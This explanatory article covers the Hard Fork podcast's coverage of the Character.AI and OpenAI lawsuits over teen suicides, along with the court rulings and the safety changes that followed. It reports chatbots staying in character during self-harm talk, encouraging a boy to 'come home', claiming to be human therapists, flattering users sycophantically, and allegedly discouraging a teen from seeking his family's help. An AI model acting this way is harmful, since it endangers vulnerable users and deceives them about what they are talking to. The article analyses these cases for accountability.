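# Hard Fork on chatbots and teen suicide: the Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits, 2024–2025

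## The podcast, the two lawsuits and the episodes that discussed them

*Hard Fork* is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times, hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. In 2024 and 2025, they discussed teenagers and chatbots several times, partly in response to two lawsuits. In each lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide say that a chatbot contributed to the death.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking with a character on Character.AI, an app where users create and chat with fictional personas. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for wrongful death, and Roose broke the story in the Times. The suit ended in a settlement. A Character.AI spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the settlement covered all the claims families had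 brought over alleged injuries to minors.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at the Times, first reported the story.

### The show, its hosts and their conflicts of interest

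In *Leaving The Times*, a 2026 farewell essay, Roose recalls going through the podcast charts and finding that he mostly liked loose chat shows, the best of which had hosts with real chemistry. So he pitched the Times a talk show with Newton, a friend who had reported for the technology site The Verge and now wrote his own newsletter, Platformer. The paper turned down their first idea, then gave them the feed that another host, Kara Swisher, had left vacant. They launched in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were soon covering AI almost exclusively.

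Episodes come out on Fridays, run for about an hour and usually cover two or three unrelated subjects. A subject may get half an hour and a guest, or a few minutes in a jokey round-up of the week's news. Roose and Newton left in August 2026 to start a company together, and The New York Times' *Hard Fork* continues without them.

Much of the show's material came from the Times newsroom. Reporters from the paper often appeared as guests, and Roose used the podcast to discuss stories he had just published. He did so with Setzer's death in Hard Fork's *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?* (2024). The guest was Laurie Segall, a journalist who runs her own company, Mostly Human Media. Roose told listeners that Segall was a friend, that he had learned of the lawsuit from her and that they had interviewed Garcia together. Nobody from Character.AI came on, but Roose relayed the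 company's answers to his questions. The hosts knew the case closely but had little distance from it, since Roose had reported the story himself and most of what they played or read aloud came from Setzer's mother.

The conflict with OpenAI arose from a lawsuit by the Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copyright infringement in training language models. Roose and Newton discussed the suit on Hard Fork the following week. At a live recording in June 2025, Altman walked on stage before the hosts had introduced him and asked whether they planned to talk about the lawsuit. He presented it as an attack on users' privacy because the Times's lawyers had asked the court to make OpenAI keep its ChatGPT logs. The hosts replied that they had no knowledge of the paper's legal strategy and no influence over it, and they declined to give their own opinions. Newton describes the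 exchange in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, where he also discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and that he is an independent contractor who does not speak for the Times.

Both ties bear on the Raine suit, since the hosts' publisher was suing OpenAI in another court and one host's partner worked for a rival. They don't bear on Garcia's suit, in which OpenAI was not a defendant. It is hard to say how such ties would affect a host's coverage. A host might be harder on OpenAI than the facts deserve, or might avoid discussing it so as not to look partisan. The paper itself did not avoid the subject, since it published Hill's investigation.

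### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

Setzer used Character.AI, the best-known companion chatbot. Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character in a continuing relationship. Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant offered for any task, though some users also treat it as a confidant. The public broadcaster KQED made the same distinction when it contrasted Character.AI with tools that can write a cover letter.

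Roose spent a month in the spring of 2024 testing how companions differ in practice, and reported the results in Hard Fork's *Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends* (2024). He made 18 AI friends on six apps. On a typical app, he first said whether he wanted a friend, a mentor or a romantic interest. He then chose personality traits and hobbies, wrote a paragraph about how he and the character had met, and in some cases had the software generate a face. The character could then remember what he told it, and on some apps it would message him first if he let it. He called these "persistent AI companions". The assistants from the big laboratories, by contrast, reminded him every few messages that he was talking to a language model.

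Roose had expected the experiment to feel hollow, and some of it did. But one evening, nervous before a talk, he texted several of his AI friends from backstage. They sent back fairly generic encouragement, and he felt better, although he knew no real friend had written it. The experience of a sceptical adult testing the product for work is little evidence of what months of such exchanges do to a lonely teenager, but it helps explain the demand. Newton noted in the same conversation that Character.AI was reporting three and a half million users a day, many of them young.

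Both kinds of chatbot use a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. After this initial training, companies train the model further to make its replies more helpful, more agreeable or safer. To write a reply, the model uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

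A companion app typically adds a character description and some notes from earlier chats to the text the model continues, so the likeliest continuation is something the character would say. An assistant instead starts from instructions to be useful. Predicting text doesn't by itself involve checking whether the user is 14 or in danger, so a company has to add that check through training or separate software.

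In the Setzer episode, Newton complained about the banner that told Character.AI users that everything the characters said was made up. He suggested that a truer label would tell them they were talking to a language model "making predictive responses" to get them to keep opening the app. Any chatbot makes predictive responses, but next-token prediction doesn't require it to maximise the time people spend with it. The claim that the responses were meant to keep users coming back is about how Character.AI designed its product, and Garcia's complaint made a similar claim.

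The two kinds differ in what they are made for, but people do not always use them that way. Roose asked his companions for restaurant tips, much as he would have asked ChatGPT. The opposite case, in which people use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion, matters more here. Torney (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on 16 September 2025 for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, counted ChatGPT as an AI companion whenever people use it for emotional or mental-health support. Adam Raine, on his parents' account, was talking to a companion by that definition, but not by one based on what the maker designed the product to do.

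Newton asked Altman on the show in 2023 whether OpenAI would make AI friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. As Roose later summed it up, Altman said the company did not really want to. Some users treated ChatGPT as a companion anyway. When OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-5, in August 2025, it faced an outcry from people who missed how the old ChatGPT behaved. The hosts took this as a sign of how attached people were becoming.

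### The episodes

The episode descriptions for The New York Times' *Hard Fork*, along with transcripts and summaries of individual episodes, show what the hosts covered and roughly how much time they spent on it.

| Date | Subject | Share of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 | Roose's month with 18 AI friends; interview with the chief executive of Nomi, a companion app | Whole episode |
| 25 October 2024 | Setzer's death and Garcia's suit, with Laurie Segall | The longer of two segments |
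| 15 August 2025 | The backlash from ChatGPT users after the release of GPT-5 | One of three segments |
| 22 August 2025 | Meta's internal rules, which let its chatbots role-play romance with children, with Jeff Horwitz of Reuters | One of three segments |
| 19 September 2025 | OpenAI's plan to identify ChatGPT users under 18 | Under four minutes of a news round-up |
| 3 October 2025 | The psychotherapist Gary Greenberg on treating ChatGPT as a patient | One of three segments |
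| 17 October 2025 | California's new technology laws, among them the first state law on AI companions | One of three segments |
| 31 October 2025 | Character.AI's decision to bar minors from open-ended chat (free conversation without a set task) | One of three segments, about 20 minutes |

Six of the eight episodes came out within eleven weeks of 2025, and the Raines filed their suit during those weeks. The hosts were clearly interested in the subject, but they treated the two deaths very differently.

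Setzer's case took up most of a 70-minute episode. Roose warned listeners at the start that the story was a hard one, and the hosts played recordings of Garcia. At the end, Newton asked how much each of them thought the chatbot had mattered. They also replayed part of the Nomi interview from five months earlier, in which they had pressed the chief executive on what his app should do when a user mentions self-harm. A year later, Hard Fork's *Character.AI’s Teen Chatbot Crackdown + Elon Musk Groks Wikipedia* (2025) returned to the case and discussed Character.AI's ban on minors as a response to the public pressure that had followed Setzer's death.

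Hard Fork did not give the Raine suit its own segment. The first episode after the filing came out three days later, on 29 August 2025. Its listed subjects were the US government's stake in the chip maker Intel, an interview with the co-chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, and the Trump family's technology projects. The next episode covered AI in schools, and the one after that covered new iPhones and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hill's article first appears in the reading list for 19 September, more than three weeks after the suit.

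Even then, the Raine family's lawsuit was background to the news that OpenAI planned to identify users under 18 and give them a restricted version of ChatGPT. A timed summary of that episode, Hard Fork's *Charlie Kirk and Online Rage + Inside Trump’s Chip Flip* (2025), places the segment on ChatGPT and teenagers between 1:05:37 and 1:09:23. The suit came up, along with a Senate hearing, as part of the reason for the plan.

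Episode descriptions and summaries leave things out, so the hosts may well have mentioned the Raines in other episodes. An obvious occasion was Hard Fork's *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (2025), which discussed SB 243, a California law that requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm. But the listings would be unlikely to leave out a half-hour segment, and those up to the end of May 2026 include none on the Raine case.

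Garcia also filed her suit in the week of a Friday episode, and the hosts discussed it at once, so timing does not explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the Setzer story was Roose's own. He had been reporting it for a week or two, and Segall had spent hours with Garcia. The Raine story was Hill's, although she could have come on as a guest, as other Times reporters did that autumn. Novelty may also have mattered. Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) describes Garcia's suit as the first of its kind in a US federal court, and by August 2025 a lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide was no longer new. The Times's own dispute with OpenAI seems a weaker explanation, because the hosts talked about OpenAI constantly and had given a segment to its users' emotional attachments eleven days before the Raines sued.

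The hosts' fullest argument about blame concerns the death of Setzer, a 14-year-old who used a companion chatbot that played a fictional character. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a character or a friend, so applying that argument to Raine's death would need further justification.

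## Can a chatbot be blamed for a suicide? The October 2024 episode and Garcia's suit

The title of the October 2024 episode raises the question of whether AI can be blamed for a teenager's suicide. Blaming Character.AI might mean saying that its chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, that the company neglected obvious precautions, or that it is legally liable. These are separate claims, because a company may be careless without causing a particular death, and its product may contribute to a death that it could not have foreseen.

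Newton's closing question on Hard Fork was how much the chatbot had mattered. Segall said she had no doubt that Setzer believed he was leaving the real world to join the character. She thought there would have been "a much different outcome" if he had never come across Character.AI, though she would not call the app the exact cause. Roose agreed, but said Setzer might have struggled even without the app and that people could debate that counterfactual all day. Newton said he couldn't tell from the outside why anyone ends their life, but that the reporting showed "major safety failures".

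All three therefore thought the company had failed to take precautions, but only Segall took a position on what would have happened without the app. None of them said whether Character.AI should lose in court.

Roose's view of the cause was narrower than Segall's. He thought that the chatbot's reluctance to break character made it hard for Setzer to get help that might have saved him. That could be true even if Setzer would have been just as desperate without the app. The day before, Segall had discussed the case on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology design. The notes to that episode, Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), say that chatbots "abused and manipulated" the boy, a stronger claim than either Roose or Newton made.

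### The evidence about Setzer

Setzer talked to an unlicensed, user-made version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes messaging it dozens of times a day. Roose reported that over those months Setzer withdrew from friends and family, got into trouble at school and lost interest in things he had enjoyed. His parents sent him to a therapist, but he went only a few times and preferred to confide in the chatbot. Garcia told Segall that her son had what she called high-functioning Asperger's, and that he had previously been an honour student who played basketball and had friends.

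The order of events supports Garcia. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her account that her son began using the app shortly after turning 14 in April 2023 and that his mental health declined severely soon afterwards. But a boy who is becoming depressed may also withdraw from people and turn to a chatbot, in which case the heavy use would be partly a symptom. The adults around him could not have distinguished cause from symptom at the time. Garcia thought the AI was one of his games. According to the case summary by Quimbee, a legal study site, his therapist did not know about the app and suspected social media.

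His journal is more specific. In his last days, after Garcia had taken his phone away, he wrote that the reality around him wasn't real and that he belonged with the character. This is good evidence of what he was thinking about, and it makes it hard to dismiss the chatbot as incidental. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without Character.AI, because a distressed teenager might have built a similar longing around something else. Listeners and readers had already asked Roose whether he would have blamed fantasy novels if they had made Setzer want to leave his own world.

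That objection has a long history. In the 1980s some American parents blamed teenage suicides on heavy metal and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, and courts rejected lawsuits against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and the game's publisher. Many people now regard both scares as moral panics, in which alarm about a new pastime far exceeded the evidence. Simple Justice's *Tuesday Talk* (2024), a legal blog post published four days after the episode, was similarly sceptical about the Setzer case. It asked who was to blame, and whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes a right to talk to an AI regardless of the outcome.

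Past false alarms are a reason to demand better evidence, but books are an imperfect comparison because a novel has the same text for every reader and cannot answer a boy who confides in it. Newton pointed out that a companion chatbot is always available, agrees with whatever a child tells it and praises the child constantly, while real friends are sometimes short-tempered or busy. This could plausibly have a stronger pull than a book on someone still learning how to get along with people. The journal can't establish whether it did in Setzer's case.

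The chats contain evidence for both sides. When Setzer wrote about harming himself, the character sometimes told him not to talk like that, but it continued the conversation in its role and never directed him to help. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it encouraged him to. Judging from his journal, "home" seems to have meant her world. But the replies were ordinary for romantic role-play, and the software did not understand what he meant. The chatbot therefore could not have intended harm, but this does little to excuse the company, which had put a system without that understanding in front of teenagers.

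Character.AI knew it had teenage users, though it is less clear how deliberately it had courted them. Newton thought it had marketed the app towards children, and Roose said at one point that it had. But the company told Roose that a significant share of its users were Generation Z or younger millennials, and most people in those groups were adults by then. His better evidence came from the app, where popular characters had names like "high school simulator". He also found that the company had built no features for minors before he and Segall contacted it, so a 14-year-old and a 24-year-old got the same product.

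### The gun in the home

Newton interrupted the discussion of chatbots to ask why a 14-year-old had access to his stepfather's gun. Roose replied that the family had believed it was out of his reach. Newton said that, according to studies, a gun in the home makes an adolescent three to four times as likely to die by suicide. He complained that Americans accept guns as a fact of life.

His figure is reasonable, although the research on adolescents gives a wider range. In a 2014 review, Anglemyer, Horvath and Rutherford pooled observational studies of people of all ages and found that the odds of suicide were about 3.2 times as high for people with access to a firearm. In 1991 the psychiatrist David Brent and colleagues compared 47 adolescents who had died by suicide with two groups of young psychiatric patients, and found guns about twice as often in the homes of those who had died. In 1993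 they compared 67 adolescents who had died by suicide with 67 other teenagers from the community, and found that the odds of suicide were about four times as high in homes with a gun. These adolescent studies are small, and homes with guns may differ from other homes in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Access to a gun makes a crisis more likely to end in death, but it does not explain why the crisis began. If the chatbot deepened Setzer's despair, both the chatbot and the gun could have contributed to his death. The gun is a strong objection only to the claim that the chatbot was the sole cause, which nobody on the show made. Locking up a gun also protects a teenager whatever the source of the despair.

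### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Shazeer had promoted the technology as something that would be "super, super helpful" to people who were lonely or depressed. Garcia (2025) cited two of his 2023 podcast interviews in her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Roose objected on the show that "we just don't have any evidence" that companions help with loneliness.

That was too strong even in October 2024. That July, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI co-founder with the same surname) had released *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* with three colleagues. In one experiment, adults recruited online spent about 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to a person or doing something else, such as watching YouTube videos. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In another experiment,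 people used a companion daily for a week and reported feeling less lonely after the sessions. The researchers attributed much of the effect to users feeling heard.

In January 2024, another team, led by Bethanie Maples at Stanford, had published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. The students were lonelier than is typical, and 3 per cent of them reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and covered only people who had kept using the app, so it could not count anyone Replika had harmed or driven away. Still, it is some evidence against the view that companion apps are only a danger to suicidal people.

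A longer trial had less encouraging results. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. The voices at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

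However, the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also lacked a group without a chatbot, and it tested a general-purpose assistant. Its findings are compatible with the Harvard results, since a conversation can lift someone's mood for an evening even if months of heavy use displace better company.

All these participants were adults. Roose had also said, correctly, that researchers did not know what companions do to young people who are still developing. In 2024 a company had some evidence that a companion might help a lonely adult for a while, but no comparable evidence for offering one to a lonely 14-year-old as a remedy.

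### Why Garcia sued Google and the founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 after leaving Google, where Shazeer said strict policies had made it hard to launch anything fun. Roose said on the show that Shazeer considered friendship a field in which a chatbot could make things up without much harm, whereas bad advice from a medical chatbot could injure someone. Newton answered that many of the most profound conflicts in people's lives are with their friends.

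Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. In August 2024 Google hired back both founders, along with other researchers, and paid to license the company's technology. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, puts the deal at $2.7 billion and notes that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI. Google told Roose that it wasn't using Character.AI's technology and had its own safety processes.

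Garcia sued about two months after the founders' return, accusing the defendants of negligence, selling a defective product and deceiving customers. She alleged that the company used addictive features to hold teenagers' attention, steered them towards sexual conversations and collected their data to train its models. She sought damages and wanted the technology taken off the market until it was safe for children.

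Her case against Google went beyond the hiring deal. She alleged that the underlying model began at Google, and that Google helped build it into the app, supplied the computing infrastructure and knew of the danger. In 2021 Google had decided not to release the founders' chatbot after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into generated text. By her account, Google let the founders take it elsewhere despite knowing the risk, and later paid for the result.

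### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of it go ahead. Her ruling did not decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

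The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, goes through her order claim by claim:

| Garcia's claim | Outcome | Conway's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Goes ahead | The app is a product where the claim concerns defects in its design |
| Negligence | Goes ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
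| Failure to warn | Goes ahead | Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sex with minors | Goes ahead | Neither side had argued properly whether text chats fall under the law |
| Deceptive trade practices | Goes ahead | Some characters insisted they were real people or had labels such as "Therapist" |
| Unjust enrichment | Goes ahead | Access to the app may not have been fair payment for Setzer's data |
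| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough |

Conway also dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Google stayed in the case, accused of making a component of the app and of helping in Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

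The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Their motion, quoted by the think tank AEI, relied on a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed claims that media had led a minor to suicide. This was in effect a legal version of the fantasy-books objection. The defendants also argued that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech.

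Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found the defendants' comparisons with other media too thinly argued and left the question open. Courthouse News overstated the ruling by reporting it as a decision that large language models are not speech.

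Outside groups disagreed sharply about that question. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told the court in a brief that a model's output comes from statistical methods applied to training data. It therefore lacks human intent and expressive purpose, the clinic argued, which would distinguish it from a novel or a song. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman thought it was plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech, but he accepted that a court could ask who the speaker is. He partly blamed the defendants for the confusion because, in his reading, they had relied on the listener's right to hear instead of asserting their own right to publish. That argument was awkward because the listener in this case was a boy who had allegedly become addicted.

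Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. Her lawyers described the case more broadly in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), writing that the core issue is whether the language model itself is a defective product.

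Goldman considers the line between design and expression illusory, because design choices are a form of expression and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The distinction would also have made causation harder to prove. The most troubling evidence was what the character wrote to Setzer, which looks like expression. Missing age checks are easier to call a design defect, but their link to his death is less direct, since Character.AI then accepted American users from the age of 13. Conway answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but Garcia would still have had to prove that at trial.

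### The settlement

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google before the case went to trial, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* for CNN. The companies also agreed that week to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

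No jury therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Garcia would not have needed to show that it was the only cause. Under Florida's usual test for negligence, she would have had to persuade a jury that the defendants' conduct probably contributed substantially to the death, and that Setzer would not have died without it. The second point is the counterfactual that Roose thought people could debate all day. The defendants could have pointed to Setzer's earlier difficulties and to the gun, and argued that suicide is a person's own act, which courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame on someone else. Garcia could have answered with the journal, the chats and the testimony of people who saw him change.

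The settlement is poor evidence either way. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a public trial over a child's death would harm it more than the payment, even if it won. The settlement also left Conway's question about speech unanswered, and her order does not bind other courts.

Character.AI later announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". That wording doesn't show how much the lawsuits contributed compared with its other troubles. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won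 the auction for the platform with an offer of just over $32 million and plans to keep it running. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026.

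## What a chatbot should do when a user talks of suicide

On Hard Fork, five months before the Setzer episode, Newton asked Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi, what his company did when a user told a companion about thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell said Nomi trusted the companion to choose the right response, using what it remembered about the user's life. He thought a scripted reply would fail people in distress, who wanted to hear from their companion and would recognise "corporate speak". He said the companion could suggest a helpline, but would do so in character.

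Newton said it seemed absurd to prioritize staying in character. Cardinell replied that people turned to a Nomi because they wanted a friend, and that in one of his own past relationships the right response had often been a hug and some reassurance. Newton objected that Cardinell, as a human, could notice if someone had begun to make a plan, while an AI was in no position to do so. Cardinell then conceded that there was a good argument for showing a crisis message, a fixed notice with a source of help, outside the companion's reply, so that the companion could keep responding in character.

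The hosts replayed the exchange in October 2024 but stopped the clip before that concession, so Cardinell sounded less flexible than he had been. Segall said such conversations were better left to a mental health professional, and asked whether a companion was meant to keep the user talking or to get them help offline. Roose thought the chatbot should drop its persona and speak plainly, and that the app should show a pop-up message, especially to a young user. Newton said nobody should be "trusting the Nomi" when a life might be in danger.

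Breaking character and showing a crisis message are separate safeguards, and there is good reason for an app to have both. A crisis message gives the user a phone number but does not change what the character writes. If Setzer had seen one during his last exchange, the character could still have encouraged him to come home.

Cardinell had a point about scripts, though. The 988 Lifeline, the US suicide and crisis line, advises people worried about a friend to ask directly about suicide, listen, help keep the friend safe, connect them with support and check in later. A script that shuts down the conversation leaves out listening. But a companion chatbot cannot lock up a gun or drive anyone to hospital, so it has to bring in a person who can. Cardinell also pointed out that Nomi was for adults only, so he was not defending in-character replies to a 14-year-old.

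Newton thought companies neglected these safeguards because moderating content is expensive and they want the engineers who would build warnings and pop-ups to work on other features. Character.AI's behaviour fits this account, since it announced several changes within days of facing a lawsuit and questions from reporters. Cardinell, by contrast, thought users would dislike a script, and a company that believes that may not add one however many engineers it has.

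### What Character.AI promised in October 2024

In the week Garcia sued, Character.AI told Roose that it would improve its detection of talk about self-harm, so that more terms would trigger a crisis message. The company also said it would rewrite the disclaimer above each chat to make it clearer that users were not talking to a human, and notify users who had been on the app for an hour.

Roose and Segall had both been testing the app. Segall told Hard Fork that they had talked to characters about self-harm without getting a crisis message, although the company said it had added one. Roose tried repeatedly on his own account and still could not make it appear. A "psychologist" character told Segall that it was a certified professional and a human behind a computer. When she told a "school bully" character that she would bring a gun to school, it first urged caution and later praised her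 courage.

A few informal chats are enough to show that the company's announcement was not evidence that the crisis message worked. They cannot establish how often the safeguards failed, and the company had only begun to introduce the changes. The one-hour notice depended on time spent, regardless of what the user had written.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine's case is harder to reconcile with the hosts' position because ChatGPT was not playing a character and, as his parents and OpenAI agree, repeatedly gave him crisis resources. They disagree about how its other replies affected him.

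The Raines say their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about suicide. They allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. They learned of the conversations only after his death, when his father looked through his phone.

Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, makes seven claims. Two allege that ChatGPT's design was defective, and two that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Each pair has one claim under negligence and one under strict liability, which does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The other three are wrongful death, unfair business practices and a survival action, which lets a dead person's estate pursue claims the person could have brought.

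The main allegation is that the harm came from how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, not from a malfunction. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated Adam's most self-destructive thoughts. One design feature at issue is memory, which carried personal details from one conversation to the next and let ChatGPT reply as though it knew Adam. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Models can learn it in training because people often rate agreeable answers highly.

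The Raines also object to how OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model their son used. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch up to May 2024 to get ahead of Google and cut months of safety testing to a week. GPT-4o's best-known episode of sycophancy came in late April 2025, about two weeks after their son died, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made the model flatter users excessively. The family's case therefore has to rest on how the model behaved before then.

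The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet nobody stepped in and no conversation ended. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also argue that OpenAI had the technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

In October 2025 the plaintiffs amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They say OpenAI instructed the model in its 2022 guidelines to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 instructed it to stay in the conversation. This raises the argument between Newton and Cardinell again in a different form. Refusing can leave a suicidal person alone, while continuing the conversation gives the model many more chances to write something harmful.

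### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that OpenAI's rules forbid.

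OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in detail. A likely cause is that, as a conversation grows, its tone and content come to influence the next reply more than safety training does. If most of the training examples were short, the model also had little training in following its rules after hundreds of messages. The weakness most affects people who treat ChatGPT as a confidant, because they are more likely to have long conversations with it.

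### The case in court

In its defence in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's permission for users under 18 and prohibited use for self-harm.

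The hundred referrals help OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT simply encouraged him. They also mean that the software responded to signs of danger about a hundred times while the conversations went on. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a bigger problem for the family, since they make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could have made his condition worse, and people with such a history most need a safeguard. The terms of use seem a weaker defence. California law requires manufacturers to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, and a teenager using ChatGPT without permission is easy to foresee.

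As of December 2026, no court has decided between these accounts. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raine case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge could take over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who asked for it said the cases shared allegations about memory, sycophancy, human-like mannerisms and constant availability, and said they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each.

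Six months later, the court was still organising the litigation. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs on about 4 August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which the group expected to become part of the same proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

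### Alerts to parents and the police

On 19 September 2025, the Hard Fork hosts discussed OpenAI's plan for users under 18, with the Raine suit as background. The plan included blocking explicit content and perhaps involving the police in extreme cases. The published summary of the segment doesn't include either host's opinion on whether ChatGPT was to blame for Adam Raine's death.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). KQED's *Child Safety Groups Demand Mental Health Guardrails* notes that licensed psychotherapists are not universally required to report self-harm either, but must intervene if a client is at immediate risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI changed its policy and announced a teen version of ChatGPT that could contact law enforcement in some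 cases, according to Semafor's *OpenAI announces teen-friendly ChatGPT amid safety concerns* (2025).

Altman told The Guardian that "it may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. He did not say which authorities OpenAI would call or how serious the danger would have to be, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

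OpenAI introduced its parental controls on 29 September. In Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls*, Newton described how they work. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and ChatGPT then monitors the teenager's conversations. If the teenager expresses thoughts of self-harm, the software sends the conversation to OpenAI employees, who decide whether the teenager is at risk and, if so, contact the parent by phone, email and app notification. Parents don't see the teenager's exact words, but they can ask for more information, such as when the conversations took place.

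OpenAI leaves the exact words out of its alerts to parents to protect some of the teenager's privacy. Newton gave the example of a queer teenager whose suicidal thoughts come partly from an unsupportive family, and who might be worse off if the parents read the chat. Even without the transcript, an alert can reveal that something is wrong to a parent the child is afraid of. Teenagers who know that strangers may read their messages may also stop confiding in ChatGPT. That would help if they talked to a person instead, but not if they told nobody.

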